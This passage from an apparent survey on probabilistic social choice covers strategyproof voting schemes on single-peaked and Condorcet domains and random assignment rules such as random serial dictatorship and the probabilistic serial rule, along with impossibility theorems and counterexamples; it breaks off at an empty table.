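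With a phantom voter, the median rule can select a compromise that random dictatorship never would. In the earlier example, 50 voters rank a, c, b and 50 rank b, c, a. These rankings are single-peaked if c lies between a and b. Adding one phantom ballot for c makes c the median of the 101 favourites. All the voters prefer c to random dictatorship if they like it nearly as much as their favourite, but they all prefer random dictatorship if they like c only slightly more than their last choice. A median that falls on a phantom ballot is therefore not always cardinally efficient.

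### What chance adds on a line

*Strategy-proof probabilistic decision schemes for one-dimensional single-peaked preferences* (Ehlers, Peters and Storcken, 2002) characterizes all the unanimous and strongly strategyproof schemes for single-peaked preferences on the real line. These schemes replace Moulin's phantom voters with fixed probability distributions. *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains* (Chatterji, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes the version of these schemes for finitely many alternatives.

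For each group of voters, the organizers choose in advance the lottery to use when everyone in the group wants the highest alternative and everyone else wants the lowest. These lotteries determine the result for all other profiles. If flatmates are voting on a thermostat setting, for example, the chance that it ends up at 19 or above depends on the group of flatmates whose favourite is at least 19. It equals the probability that this group's lottery gives to settings from 19 up. Adding members to a group must never lower this probability.

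| Setting | Flatmates who want at least this | Chance of at least this: random dictatorship | Median | Even mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 4/5 | 1 | 9/10 |
| 19 | 3 | 3/5 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 20 | 2 | 2/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 21 | 2 | 2/5 | 0 | 1/5 |

Flatmate 3, whose favourite is 19, cannot gain by lying. An honest ballot counts towards "at least 18" and "at least 19" and against "at least 20" and "at least 21". A false ballot can only lower the chances of the first two outcomes or raise the chances of the last two, which moves probability away from 19. A voter with single-peaked preferences likes this less, whatever their utilities.

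Randomization adds little on single-peaked domains. Peters, Roy and colleagues (2014) proved in *Probabilistic strategy-proof rules over single-peaked domains* that, if such a domain is rich enough, every unanimous and strategyproof scheme on it is a probability mixture of unanimous and strategyproof deterministic rules. Uniform random dictatorship is an example. Drawing one of the five flatmates at random gives the same lottery as drawing a number k from 1 to 5 and choosing the k-th lowest favourite. Organizers who dislike the randomness can instead use k = 3, which selects the median favourite.

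Voters may still want a coin toss when there is an even number of them. Suppose four flatmates' favourite temperatures are 17, 18, 20 and 21 degrees. A coin toss between the second lowest and third lowest favourites, here 18 and 20, is strongly strategyproof and favours neither the cold nor the warm side.

### Why compromise needs this structure

Single-peakedness is close to necessary for a strategyproof scheme that allows compromise. The compromise property in *A characterization of single-peaked preferences via random social choice functions* (Chatterji, Sen and Zeng, 2016) applies when half the voters share one ranking, the other half share another, and the two rankings have different first choices but the same second choice. It requires that this second choice have some chance of winning.

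Two alternatives x and y are free at the top if some allowed ranking begins x, y and another is identical except that it begins y, x. Suppose that a chain of such pairs connects any two alternatives. If the allowed rankings then permit a scheme that is unanimous, strongly strategyproof, based only on first choices and open to compromise, they must be single-peaked, though the alternatives may form a tree rather than a line. The tree is like a rail network without loops, where a voter prefers every station on the way from her favourite to a given station over that station.

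For the key step, suppose half the voters have a as their favourite and the other half have b, and treat each half as one voter. If a and b are free at the top, the first half could rank a first and b second, then swap them. After the swap, b is everyone's favourite, so it must win for certain. The swap moves probability only between a and b, so no other alternative had any chance before it. When all rankings are possible, every pair is free at the top, so an alternative c gets no probability even if every voter ranks it second. If c lies between a and b, nobody ranks a and b as their top two, and the argument fails.

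Conversely, every single-peaked domain has a suitable scheme. The organizers draw a target alternative at random, with every alternative having a positive probability of being drawn. They then choose the alternative closest to the target among those on the paths between voters' favourites. In the example with two groups of 50, if the target is equally likely to be a, b or c, then c is chosen with probability one third.

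Decisions with several parts, such as the flatmates' joint choice of a temperature and a time for quiet hours, need separate treatment because pairs of alternatives may not be free at the top. Chatterji and Zeng (2018), in *Random Mechanism Design on Multidimensional Domains*, proved that a similar compromise property requires a multidimensional form of single-peakedness, again under a condition on how rich the domain is. But Dutta, Peters and Sen (2002) showed that when the alternatives fill a region of two or more dimensions and voters may have any strictly convex single-peaked preferences, only random dictatorships are unanimous and strongly strategyproof.

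Preferences may also be single-peaked only at the extremes. Chatterji and colleagues describe a city with a dense centre and a suburb on each side, each reached by a single railway line. People choosing the site of a public facility have single-peaked preferences along the suburban lines, but those who live in the centre may rank central sites in any order. With these preferences, every unanimous and strongly strategyproof scheme gives each voter a fixed weight, and if every voter's favourite site is in the centre, the scheme is a random dictatorship with these weights.

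The disorder in the centre also limits what the organizers can do in the suburbs. Compared with that random dictatorship, they can move probability along a suburban line towards the centre but never away from it. Suppose three voters with equal weights live on the same line. Two want the outermost stop, and the third wants the next stop in. The median is the outermost stop, but any strongly strategyproof scheme with these weights must give the third voter's stop at least a one in three chance.

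### Elections that have a Condorcet winner

Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, studied a much larger domain, the set of all profiles with a Condorcet winner. When the number of voters is odd, it contains every single-peaked profile. The domain restricts combinations of ballots, so any individual ranking can appear as long as the whole profile has a Condorcet winner.

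On this domain the Condorcet rule picks the Condorcet winner, and it is strongly strategyproof. If a voter's lie changes the winner from x to y, the voter must have moved y above x on the ballot, so they truly prefer x to y.

With an odd number of voters and at least three alternatives, the only other strongly strategyproof schemes are random dictatorships and mixtures of a random dictatorship with the Condorcet rule. The theorem assumes only that each alternative is certain to win in some profile. Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly proved the deterministic version in 2003, in which the Condorcet rule is the only option besides dictatorship. Here too, randomization only lets organizers mix deterministic rules.

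This strategyproofness covers only lies after which there is still a Condorcet winner. A real voter's lie might create a majority cycle that leaves no Condorcet winner, and the scheme would then need some rule for choosing an outcome. Brandt and his co-authors proved that allowing even one profile without a Condorcet winner can leave only random dictatorships.

Suppose a scheme for three voters uses the Condorcet rule with probability 3/4 and uniform random dictatorship with probability 1/4, and we want to extend it to this cycle:

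| Voter | Ranking in the cycle | Swap that creates a Condorcet winner | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | b, a, c | b |
| 2 | b, c, a | c, b, a | c |
| 3 | c, a, b | a, c, b | a |

If voter 3 makes the swap, a wins under the Condorcet rule, and b gets only the 1/12 from voter 2's share of the random dictatorship. Voter 3 ranks b last both before and after the swap. So if b had more than 1/12 in the cycle, a voter 3 who truly ranks c, a, b could make b less likely by making the swap. If b had less than 1/12, a voter 3 who truly ranks a, c, b could make b less likely by pretending to rank c, a, b.

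The probability of b in the cycle must therefore be 1/12. By the same argument, the swaps by voters 1 and 2 fix the probabilities of c and a at 1/12 each. The three probabilities then add up to 1/4, so the scheme cannot exist. In general they add up to the weight of the random dictatorship, so that weight must be 1.

The cycle can be extended to larger odd electorates by adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings. The theorem requires the enlarged domain to be connected, which means roughly that voters can move between any two profiles by swapping neighbouring alternatives without leaving the domain. Adding a profile that differs from every other in at least two ballots does not threaten strategyproofness, because no single voter can reach it by lying.

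With an even number of voters, the Condorcet domain is not connected, because no single voter can change the Condorcet winner from one alternative to another. This makes some unusual schemes strategyproof. With three alternatives, for example, the organizers could discard one ballot that ranks the Condorcet winner first and draw a winner at random from the remaining ballots. Brandt and colleagues recover their theorem for even numbers of voters by adding a fixed ballot that breaks majority ties.

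The Condorcet rule also prevents groups from gaining by lying together. If a group changes the winner from x to y, at least one member who prefers x must have ranked y above it, and that member is worse off. Under random dictatorship, groups can gain. If all 100 voters in the two-group example like c nearly as much as their favourite, they all gain by naming c instead. For any number of voters, only dictatorships and the Condorcet rule can prevent such group manipulation on this domain.

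### Small domains that force random dictatorship

The impossibility can persist even when most rankings are forbidden. In 2003, Aswal, Chatterji and Sen introduced linked domains, on which every unanimous and strategyproof deterministic rule is a dictatorship. Two alternatives are connected if each can be ranked first with the other second. A domain is linked if the alternatives can be listed so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two before it. With ten alternatives, 17 connected pairs are enough, so a linked domain can contain as few as 34 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. The single-peaked domain has 512 rankings but is not linked, because each alternative is connected only to its neighbours on the line.

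A domain that forces deterministic rules to be dictatorships does not always force schemes to be random dictatorships. Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2014), in *Random dictatorship domains*, constructed domains on which every unanimous and strategyproof deterministic rule is a dictatorship, yet some anonymous scheme is unanimous, strongly strategyproof and not a random dictatorship. Randomization therefore adds possibilities on these domains that it does not add on the line. Their 2012 working paper gives stronger versions of the linked condition that do force random dictatorship.

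Limits on committee size have a similar effect. Roy and Sadhukhan (2021), in *Formation of committees under constraints through random voting rules*, studied voters who judge each candidate separately. If a committee may have any size, a majority vote on each candidate is strategyproof. Under any real restriction on size, random dictatorships are the only strongly strategyproof schemes that can choose every permitted committee.

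Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, extended the theory to lotteries over shortlists from which someone later picks a winner. If voters may have their own beliefs about that final choice, only random dictatorships are unanimous and strategyproof. If they consider every shortlisted alternative equally likely to win, the organizers can also draw a pair of voters, with fixed probabilities, and shortlist their favourites. With exactly three alternatives and at least four voters, there are also unanimous and strategyproof rules that are not mixtures of deterministic ones.

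In *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2025) study rules that only have to prevent small, local lies. They found a condition that a domain must meet if every unanimous deterministic rule of this kind is to be a dictatorship. It is not known whether the condition is also sufficient, but it is sufficient when rules must prevent all lies.

### How well real preferences fit

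Lederer (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, cites four works published between 2006 and 2023 as strong evidence that most real elections have a Condorcet winner. This makes the Condorcet rule more attractive but not strategyproof, because organizers cannot stop voters from creating a cycle. The risk of manipulation is greatest in close elections. A single ballot changes a lead by at most two votes, so with an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner who leads every pairwise contest by at least three votes will win whatever any one voter does.

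Perfect single-peakedness is a stronger assumption, and one unusual voter is enough to violate it. It is plausible when voters are choosing a temperature or a site along a road, but less so when they are choosing among candidates who differ on several issues.

The median rule does not depend on everyone having single-peaked preferences, though. It uses only each voter's favourite, so it can handle any ballot, even a false one, and a voter with single-peaked preferences has no reason to lie, whatever the others' preferences are. If flatmate 5 liked 21 degrees best and 18 second, they could get 18 instead of 19 by naming 18 as their favourite. The other four would still do best by being honest.

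## What are the limits when objects are handed out by lot?

Assigning rooms, jobs or school places is another setting where preferences are restricted, because people care only about what they receive. In the basic assignment model, each of n people receives one of n objects, without money. Each person ranks the objects, and a scheme turns these rankings into a lottery over assignments. Until we discuss ties, we assume that rankings are strict.

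Handing out objects by lot is a vote on the possible assignments, as in the earlier example of flatmates dividing rooms. The ballots have ties because each voter is indifferent between assignments that give them the same object.

A voting scheme that accepts ties must accept these ballots, so it is also an assignment scheme. If it is anonymous and neutral, it satisfies equal treatment of equals. Suppose persons 1 and 2 rank the objects identically. Exchanging their ballots then has the same effect as renaming every assignment so that the two of them trade objects. By anonymity, the exchange leaves the lottery unchanged. By neutrality, the renaming changes the lottery only by making the same trade in every assignment. The lottery therefore stays the same when the two trade objects, so they have the same chance of receiving each object.

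Impossibility theorems about assignment therefore carry over to voting. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, proved that with at least four people, no assignment scheme satisfies equal treatment of equals, ex ante efficiency and strong strategyproofness together. So when the vote is on the 24 ways to assign four objects to four people, no anonymous and neutral voting scheme for weak preferences can satisfy both ex ante efficiency and strong strategyproofness.

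Impossibility theorems for voting do not automatically carry over to assignment, because their proofs may use ballots that never arise in an assignment problem. For example, when people rank the objects strictly, Bogomolnaia and Moulin's probabilistic serial rule is ex ante efficient, weakly strategyproof and fair. The earlier theorem on voting with ties rules out this combination for voting in general.

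### From picking to eating

Under random serial dictatorship, people take turns in a random order, each picking their favourite remaining object. According to *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2026), this is one of the most common ways to assign student rooms, and organizers also use it for oversubscribed tickets. As in voting, it is strongly strategyproof and ex post efficient.

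Suppose persons 1 and 2 rank four objects a, b, c, d, and persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, c, d. If persons 1 and 2 choose first, the second of them takes b, and if persons 3 and 4 choose first, the second of them takes a. Each case happens in 4 of the 24 orders, so everyone has a 1/12 chance of getting the other pair's favorite object.

Nobody can fix this by trading after the draw. When person 1 holds b, person 2 holds a and wants to keep it. Before the draw, however, person 1 could give up a 1/12 chance of b for person 3's 1/12 chance of a, and both would gain. The probabilistic serial rule removes the need for such trades:

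| Chances of person 1 (and person 2) | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probabilistic serial rule | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

For persons 3 and 4, the columns for a and b are swapped. Everyone's chance of getting their favourite rises from 5/12 to 1/2, and nobody's chance of getting c or d changes.

The probabilistic serial rule treats each object as a loaf of bread:

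1. At time 0, everyone starts eating their favourite loaf, at a speed of one loaf per unit of time.
2. When a loaf runs out, the people eating it move to their favourite among those that are left.
3. At time 1, all the loaves are gone. The fraction of a loaf that a person has eaten is their probability of getting that object.

In the example, persons 1 and 2 finish a at time 1/2, and persons 3 and 4 finish b at the same time. All four then eat c until time 3/4 and d until time 1.

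The organizers still need a lottery that matches these shares and gives each person exactly one object. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved that one exists whenever each person's shares add up to 1 and each object's shares also add up to 1. Here the organizers can toss one coin between persons 1 and 2 for a, another between persons 3 and 4 for b, and a third to divide c and d between the two losers.

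The rule is ex ante efficient. A lottery is inefficient only if some people could gain by trading shares in a circle, each giving up part of one object for an equal part of one they like more. Anyone who ate part of x but prefers y started on x only once y had run out, so y ran out before x. If such a circle of trades existed, each object in it would have to run out before itself, which is impossible.

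The rule is also strongly envy-free. A person eats only from their top k objects until all of those are gone. Everyone eats at the same speed, so nobody else can have eaten more of those objects than that person has.

### A lie that pays

The probabilistic serial rule is not strongly strategyproof. Consider three people with these rankings:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, c, b |
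| 3 | b, a, c |

If everyone is honest, persons 1 and 2 finish a at time 1/2. Person 1 then joins person 3 at b, and they finish it at time 3/4. Person 3 ends up with 3/4 of b and 1/4 of c.

Nobody else wants b at first, so person 3 could leave it for later by falsely reporting the order a, b, c. All three people would then eat a until time 1/3, and persons 1 and 3 would share b equally. Person 3 would get 1/3 of a, 1/2 of b and 1/6 of c. The lie lowers their chance of b from 3/4 to 1/2 but raises their chance of a or b from 3/4 to 5/6. If b is worth 1 to them and c is worth 0, the lie raises their expected value whenever a is worth more than 3/4.

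Person 3 needs to know the other rankings to be sure that this works. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility* (2020) shows that under the probabilistic serial rule, people do best by ranking honestly if they believe that all rankings by the others are equally likely. The paper also proves that a small change in beliefs can remove this protection. Suppose people expect the others' rankings to be independent draws from a common distribution. With at least four people, no ex ante efficient scheme that treats equals equally can deter lies under all such beliefs close to a given one.

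The conflict fades when there are many copies of each object, such as places at the same school. *Fairness and Efficiency in a Random Assignment* (Nesterov, 2014) cites two results from 2010 showing that, as the number of copies grows, the inefficiency of random serial dictatorship vanishes, and so does the incentive to lie under the probabilistic serial rule. But with only one copy of each object, random serial dictatorship is ex ante inefficient for almost all preference profiles once the number of people is large.

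### A market for probabilities

Both rules ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose three people all rank a, b, c and value a at 1 and c at 0. Persons 1 and 2 value b at 0.1, and person 3 values it at 0.9. Any scheme that uses only rankings and treats equals equally must give everyone a 1/3 chance of each object. All three would prefer to give b to person 3 and toss a coin to decide which of the others gets a. The expected value would rise from 0.37 to 0.5 for persons 1 and 2, and from 0.63 to 0.9 for person 3.

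In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a market that can find such lotteries. Everyone receives the same budget of artificial money, and each object has a price per unit of probability. Each person buys the lottery they like best among those they can afford, choosing the cheapest if several are equally good. The organizers look for prices at which the probabilities people demand for each object add up to one.

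In the example, suppose each person has a budget of 1/3 and a, b and c cost 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Person 3 buys b for certain. Persons 1 and 2 each buy a 1/2 chance of a and take a 1/2 chance of c, which is free.

*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) gives short proofs that the market's outcome is envy-free and cardinally efficient. Nobody envies anyone else because everyone has the same budget and could have bought anyone else's lottery. The outcome is efficient because any lottery that someone prefers to their own must cost more, and any they like equally must cost at least as much. An assignment that made someone better off and nobody worse off would therefore cost more in total, which is impossible because every assignment hands out the same objects and so has the same total cost.

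The market is not strategyproof, however. If person 3 claims to value b at only 0.2, the prices above no longer work, because person 3 would then also want to buy a. The only prices that balance the market are 10/11, 1/11 and 0. Person 3 buys a 19/27 chance of b and an 8/27 chance of a, which are really worth 0.93 to them instead of 0.9. (These prices would balance the market under honest reports too, so the lie helps only if the organizers would otherwise have chosen the first set.)

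Suitable prices can also be hard to find. Becker and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that even approximating them is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve many other equilibrium problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The mathematician David Gale conjectured that no other scheme could fix the incentive problem without giving up efficiency or fairness. Zhou (1990) proved the conjecture in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*.

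### The impossibility theorems

The main theorems differ in what people report and in how much fairness, efficiency and strategyproofness they require. Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, extended the probabilistic serial rule to rankings with ties and found that it then loses even weak strategyproofness. They proved that this loss is unavoidable. No scheme satisfies all the conditions in any row of this table:

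| Theorem | Reports | People | Fairness | Efficiency | Strategyproofness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Utilities | At least 3 | Same expected utility for people with the same utilities | Cardinal | No lie raises expected utility |
| Bogomolnaia and Moulin | Strict rankings | At least 4 | Equal treatment of equals | Ex ante | Strong |
| Katta and Sethuraman | Rankings with ties | At least 3 | Strong envy-freeness | Ex ante | Weak |
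| Nesterov, first theorem | Strict rankings | At least 3 | Strong envy-freeness | Ex post | Strong |
| Nesterov, second theorem | Strict rankings | At least 4 | Weak envy-freeness | Ex ante | Strong |
| Nesterov, third theorem | Strict rankings | At least 4 | Everyone does at least as well as with an equal chance of every object | Ex ante | Strong |

A natural way to hand out objects is to give everyone an equal chance of each one and then let people trade chances until no more trades are possible. Nesterov's last theorem shows that no version of this procedure can be both strongly strategyproof and ex ante efficient.

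Nesterov also argues that weak envy-freeness matters in practice. If a scheme fails it, someone can show from the ballots alone that another person received a better lottery, and could use this as evidence of discrimination.

The proof of his first theorem uses the three-person example from above. Suppose a scheme is ex post efficient and strongly envy-free. When everyone is honest, its probabilities follow in four steps:

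1. Person 3 never gets a, because whoever had b would want to swap with them.
2. Persons 1 and 2 both like a best, so to avoid envy each must have a 1/2 chance of it.
3. Person 2 never gets b. If they did, person 1 would have a and person 3 would have c, and persons 2 and 3 would want to swap. Person 2 therefore gets c the other half of the time.
4. Persons 1 and 3 both rank c last, so to avoid envy they must split its remaining probability equally. Each gets c with probability 1/4, which leaves person 3 with a 3/4 chance of b.

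Now suppose person 3 reports a, b, c. All three people rank a first, so each gets it with probability 1/3. Person 2 still never gets b, because if they did, whoever got c would want to swap. Person 2 therefore gets c with probability 2/3. Persons 1 and 3 now have identical ballots and share the rest equally, so each gets c with probability 1/6. Person 3's chance of getting a or b rises from 3/4 to 5/6, so the scheme is not strongly strategyproof.

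The probabilistic serial rule produces these same probabilities, so person 3 benefits from the lie under every scheme with these two properties. To extend the example to larger groups, we can give each additional person a separate favourite object that the first three like less than a, b and c.

In Katta and Sethuraman's proof, the only change is that person 3 likes a and b equally, and c less. Efficiency still requires that person 3 have no chance of a, because persons 1 and 2 both prefer a to b and person 3 would be willing to swap a for b, so the probabilities are the same as before. Falsely reporting the order a, b, c again raises person 3's chance of getting a or b from 3/4 to 5/6, and this chance is now all that person 3 cares about. The lie therefore benefits person 3 whatever their utilities are, so the scheme is not even weakly strategyproof.

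### How much envy a random order causes

Nesterov's first theorem implies that random serial dictatorship cannot be strongly envy-free, even though everyone is equally likely to have each place in the order. Connor and colleagues report that Wikipedia's article on the rule wrongly described it as envy-free until recently.

The same three people provide a counterexample:

| Order | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets |
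|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a | c | b |
| 1, 3, 2 | a | c | b |
| 2, 1, 3 | b | a | c |
| 2, 3, 1 | c | a | b |
| 3, 1, 2 | a | c | b |
| 3, 2, 1 | c | a | b |

Suppose person 1 likes b almost as much as a and finds c worthless. Person 1 gets a or b in four of the six orders, while person 3 gets b in five. Person 1 therefore values person 3's lottery almost 5/4 as much as their own. Copying person 3's ballot would not help, because the two of them would then compete for b and each would get it only half the time.

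The envy ratio of a scheme is the highest such ratio across all preferences and all pairs of people. For random serial dictatorship, it is at most 2. The proof starts by pairing each order in which person A comes before person B with the order in which the two trade places.

- When A comes first, A could have taken the object that B gets later, so A likes their own object at least as much.
- When B comes first, B chooses from exactly the objects that A could choose from in the other order. So A likes what they got in that order at least as much as what B gets now.

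So A values B's two objects together at most twice as much as the one object A gets when going first. Averaging over all pairs of orders gives the bound.

Connor and colleagues proved in July 2026 that the ratio is exactly √2, or about 1.41. Earlier examples had already come arbitrarily close to this value. The ratio is the same when there are more objects than people, people pick in several rounds with a new random order each time, and a collection is worth the sum of its objects' values. If every round uses the same order as the first, the ratio is between 1.5 and 1.71.

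A scheme that removes envy completely and keeps strong strategyproofness can guarantee an efficient assignment with probability at most 2/n for n people, or 2% for 100 people. Basteck and Ehlers (2026) cite this result from their earlier work in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*.

### Objects that go to waste

So far we have assumed that everyone would accept any object. In practice, a family may prefer a private school to some public schools, and a patient cannot accept an incompatible kidney. An object may then go unused in one draw, while someone who would have accepted it gets nothing in another.

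Basteck and Ehlers give an example with three objects, a, b and c, and four people who each accept only two of the objects. Person 1 prefers a to c, person 2 prefers b to c, and persons 3 and 4 prefer b to a. Under random serial dictatorship, c goes unused with probability 1/6, because nobody takes it in the 4 of 24 orders where persons 1 and 2 both choose before the other two. Person 1 would accept c, but gets nothing in four other orders, which also happens with probability 1/6.

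No efficient assignment leaves c unused while person 1 has nothing, so the waste arises only across draws, with c unused in some and person 1 getting nothing in others. Basteck and Ehlers measure this waste by the largest q for which some object goes unused with probability at least q and some person who would accept it gets nothing with probability at least q.

They proved that with at least four people and three objects, q is at least 1/6 under every scheme that is strongly strategyproof and ex post efficient and treats equals equally. Random serial dictatorship achieves this bound with exactly four people or exactly three objects. If we instead add up the probabilities of going without for everyone who would accept the object, the minimum is 1/4, which random serial dictatorship achieves with three objects.

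Random deferred acceptance can reduce the waste by drawing a separate priority order for each object. People apply to objects in order of preference, and each object provisionally goes to the applicant with the highest priority for it. In the example, c goes unused with probability only 1/9. This scheme is strongly strategyproof and treats equals equally, but it is not ex post efficient. It can also favour one of two people whose rankings are identical except that one accepts one more object. Basteck and Ehlers leave open whether any strongly strategyproof scheme that treats equals equally can avoid this kind of waste completely.

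### Comparing lotteries by which is more likely to win

The theorems on strict rankings leave some room if people have pairwise-comparison preferences, under which a person prefers the lottery that is more likely to give them the better object. Envy-freeness then becomes easier to satisfy than the strong version based on stochastic dominance, while efficiency becomes harder. In June 2026, Brandt compared four schemes by this standard:

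| Scheme | Efficient | Envy-free |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Fails with 4 or more people | Fails with 7 or more people |
| Probabilistic serial rule | Fails with 4 or more people | Yes |
| Maximal lottery over assignments | Yes | Fails with 5 or more people |
| Hylland-Zeckhauser market | Yes | Yes |

In the seven-person example for random serial dictatorship, the envious person's chance of doing better with the other lottery exceeds their chance of doing worse by only 1/1764.

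The inefficiency of the probabilistic serial rule is more serious. Becker and colleagues cite simulations from 2022 in which a different lottery would have been better for everyone in more than a quarter of the sampled profiles with four people and in over 90% of those with seven, and random serial dictatorship did even worse.

The market can work from rankings alone if people choose among affordable lotteries by pairwise comparison. In our three-person example, the market gives b to person 3 and tosses a coin for a between persons 1 and 2, with the loser getting c. Person 1 does not envy person 3 by this test, because the coin toss is as likely to give something better than b as something worse. But if person 1 values lotteries by expected utility and likes b almost as much as a, person 3's share is worth almost twice person 1's to person 1, which is more envy than random serial dictatorship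 can cause.

Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof under pairwise comparison, but the probabilistic serial rule is not when there are five or more people. Brandt conjectures that no scheme based on strict rankings can combine this form of strategyproofness with pairwise-comparison efficiency and equal treatment of equals.

Becker and colleagues also conjecture that when people may report ties between objects, no scheme satisfies all three of equal treatment of equals, ex ante efficiency and weak strategyproofness. If true, this would strengthen Katta and Sethuraman's theorem by replacing strong envy-freeness with equal treatment of equals, a much milder condition. It would also match the theorem on voting with ties.

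## Is a random order the only rule that meets the basic demands?

Random serial dictatorship treats equals equally and is ex post efficient and strongly strategyproof. As the last section showed, no scheme for four or more people can have these properties and also be ex ante efficient or strongly envy-free. But another scheme might have the same three properties and serve people better. For very small groups, random serial dictatorship is the only scheme with all three. This isn't true in general, although researchers long suspected it was.

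### Why the conjecture looked plausible

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that with three people and three objects, only random serial dictatorship has all three properties. Two schemes count as the same here if each person's chance of getting each object is always the same under both.

The three-person example from the last section shows how the properties can determine every probability. Person 1 ranks a, b, c, person 2 ranks a, c, b, and person 3 ranks b, a, c. We also need Gibbard's condition that swapping two neighbouring objects on a ballot leaves that person's chances of the other objects unchanged.

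1. Suppose first that person 3 reports a, b, c. If person 2 also swapped b and c, all three ballots would be identical and everyone would get a with probability 1/3. The swap cannot change person 2's chance of a, so it is 1/3 without the swap too.
2. Person 2 never gets b, so, as in the last section, they get c with probability 2/3, and persons 1 and 3 get it with probability 1/6 each.
3. Now person 3 reports b, a, c. This swap leaves their chance of c at 1/6. Efficiency rules out a, so they get b with probability 5/6.
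4. If person 2 swapped b and c, persons 1 and 2 would have the same ballot and each would get a half the time. Person 2's chance of a is therefore 1/2, and they get c otherwise. Person 1 gets what is left, which is a with probability 1/2, b with 1/6 and c with 1/3.

These are exactly the probabilities under random serial dictatorship.

Researchers also found that several procedures lead to the same lottery. *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (Basteck, 2025) traces these results back to Knuth in 1996 and Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez in 1998. They studied a procedure that deals out the objects at random and then lets people trade. Everyone points to the person who holds their favourite object, those who form a circle trade and leave, and the rest repeat the process. In the example, person 3 ends up with b unless the deal gives a to person 2, b to person 1 and c to person 3. That deal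 comes up one time in six, so person 3's chance of b is again 5/6.

Sophie Bade proved a much more general version in 2020. She showed that randomly assigning the roles in any deterministic rule that is efficient, strategyproof and non-bossy always produces random serial dictatorship. A rule is non-bossy if people cannot change what others get without changing what they get themselves.

These equivalences did not prove the conjecture, because a scheme need not be a mixture of deterministic rules. Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023), in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship*, showed that with three or more people, some strongly strategyproof and ex post efficient schemes are not mixtures of deterministic rules with the same properties. They also reduced a stronger form of the conjecture to computing the rank of a matrix, which has more than 600 billion columns for five people.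 Earlier versions of their paper reported a computer proof for up to five people, but they withdrew the proof after coming to doubt the program.

### How the conjecture failed

Aytek Erdil found the first counterexamples in 2014, for problems in which people may prefer nothing to some of the objects. According to *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2021), he showed that a strongly strategyproof scheme is less wasteful than random serial dictatorship and improves on it.

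*On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2025) refutes the conjecture even when everyone accepts every object. Its counterexamples cover every problem with at least five people and at least five objects, so the withdrawn result for five people was wrong.

The construction has two stages. The designer first changes the lottery slightly for a few preference profiles, without treating people equally, and then restores equal treatment by assigning the roles at random. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, give a simpler version for four people and at least five objects, which they obtain by removing one person from Basteck and Ehlers's scheme. It changes the lottery for profiles like this one:

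| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 2 | e, a, c, b, d |
| 3 | e, b, c, a, d |
| 4 | e, d, c, a, b |

Under random serial dictatorship, person 1 gets a with probability 3/4, b with 1/6 and c with 1/12. The new scheme moves a small probability ε from c to b by changing the weights of four assignments:

| Order of choice | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Change in probability |
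|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | c | a | b | e | −ε |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | a | c | e | d | −ε |
| 3, 2, 1, 4 | b | a | e | d | +ε |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | a | c | b | e | +ε |

The lottery remains ex post efficient because each assignment results from some order of choice. The changes cancel out for persons 2, 3 and 4, so their chances stay the same. Person 1 can gain without anyone losing because there are more objects than people, so c goes unused more often and b less often.

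Persons 2, 3 and 4 have no new reason to lie, since the adjustment never affects their own chances. Person 1 could direct the extra ε to a by ranking b above a, or have the ε taken from d instead of c by ranking d above c. But either lie reduces person 1's chance of a better object under the original random order by at least 1/24, so person 1 cannot gain if ε is below 1/24.

The organizers then assign the four roles at random. The profile above triggers the adjustment in only one of the 24 possible role assignments, so person 1's chance of b rises by ε/24, which is less than 1/576. With five people and five objects, every object must be given out, so the fifth person has to make the opposite exchange, giving up some of their chance of b for c.

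### Exactly when the random order is unique

Ben Zaquen and Holzman settled the question for every number of people and objects, assuming that everyone prefers any object to nothing.

| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects | 5 or more objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 people | unique | unique | unique | unique |
| 3 people | unique | unique | unique | unique |
| 4 people | other schemes exist | other schemes exist | unique | other schemes exist |
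| 5 or more people | other schemes exist | other schemes exist | other schemes exist | other schemes exist |

Four people with four objects had been the hardest case. Computers had verified that a random order is the only rule that meets the basic demands there, and Ben Zaquen and Holzman proved it by hand, checking many subcases. With more than three people, the random order is unique only in this case.

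The easiest counterexample has two objects and four people. Suppose two people prefer a and the other two prefer b. Under random serial dictatorship, the first two people in the order take the objects. With probability 1/3 they both prefer the same object, so the second gets the one they like less. The organizers can avoid this by drawing one person at random from each pair and giving each their favourite. If the four people do not split two against two, the organizers use the random order.

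| Chances of each person in an even split | Favourite | Other object | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
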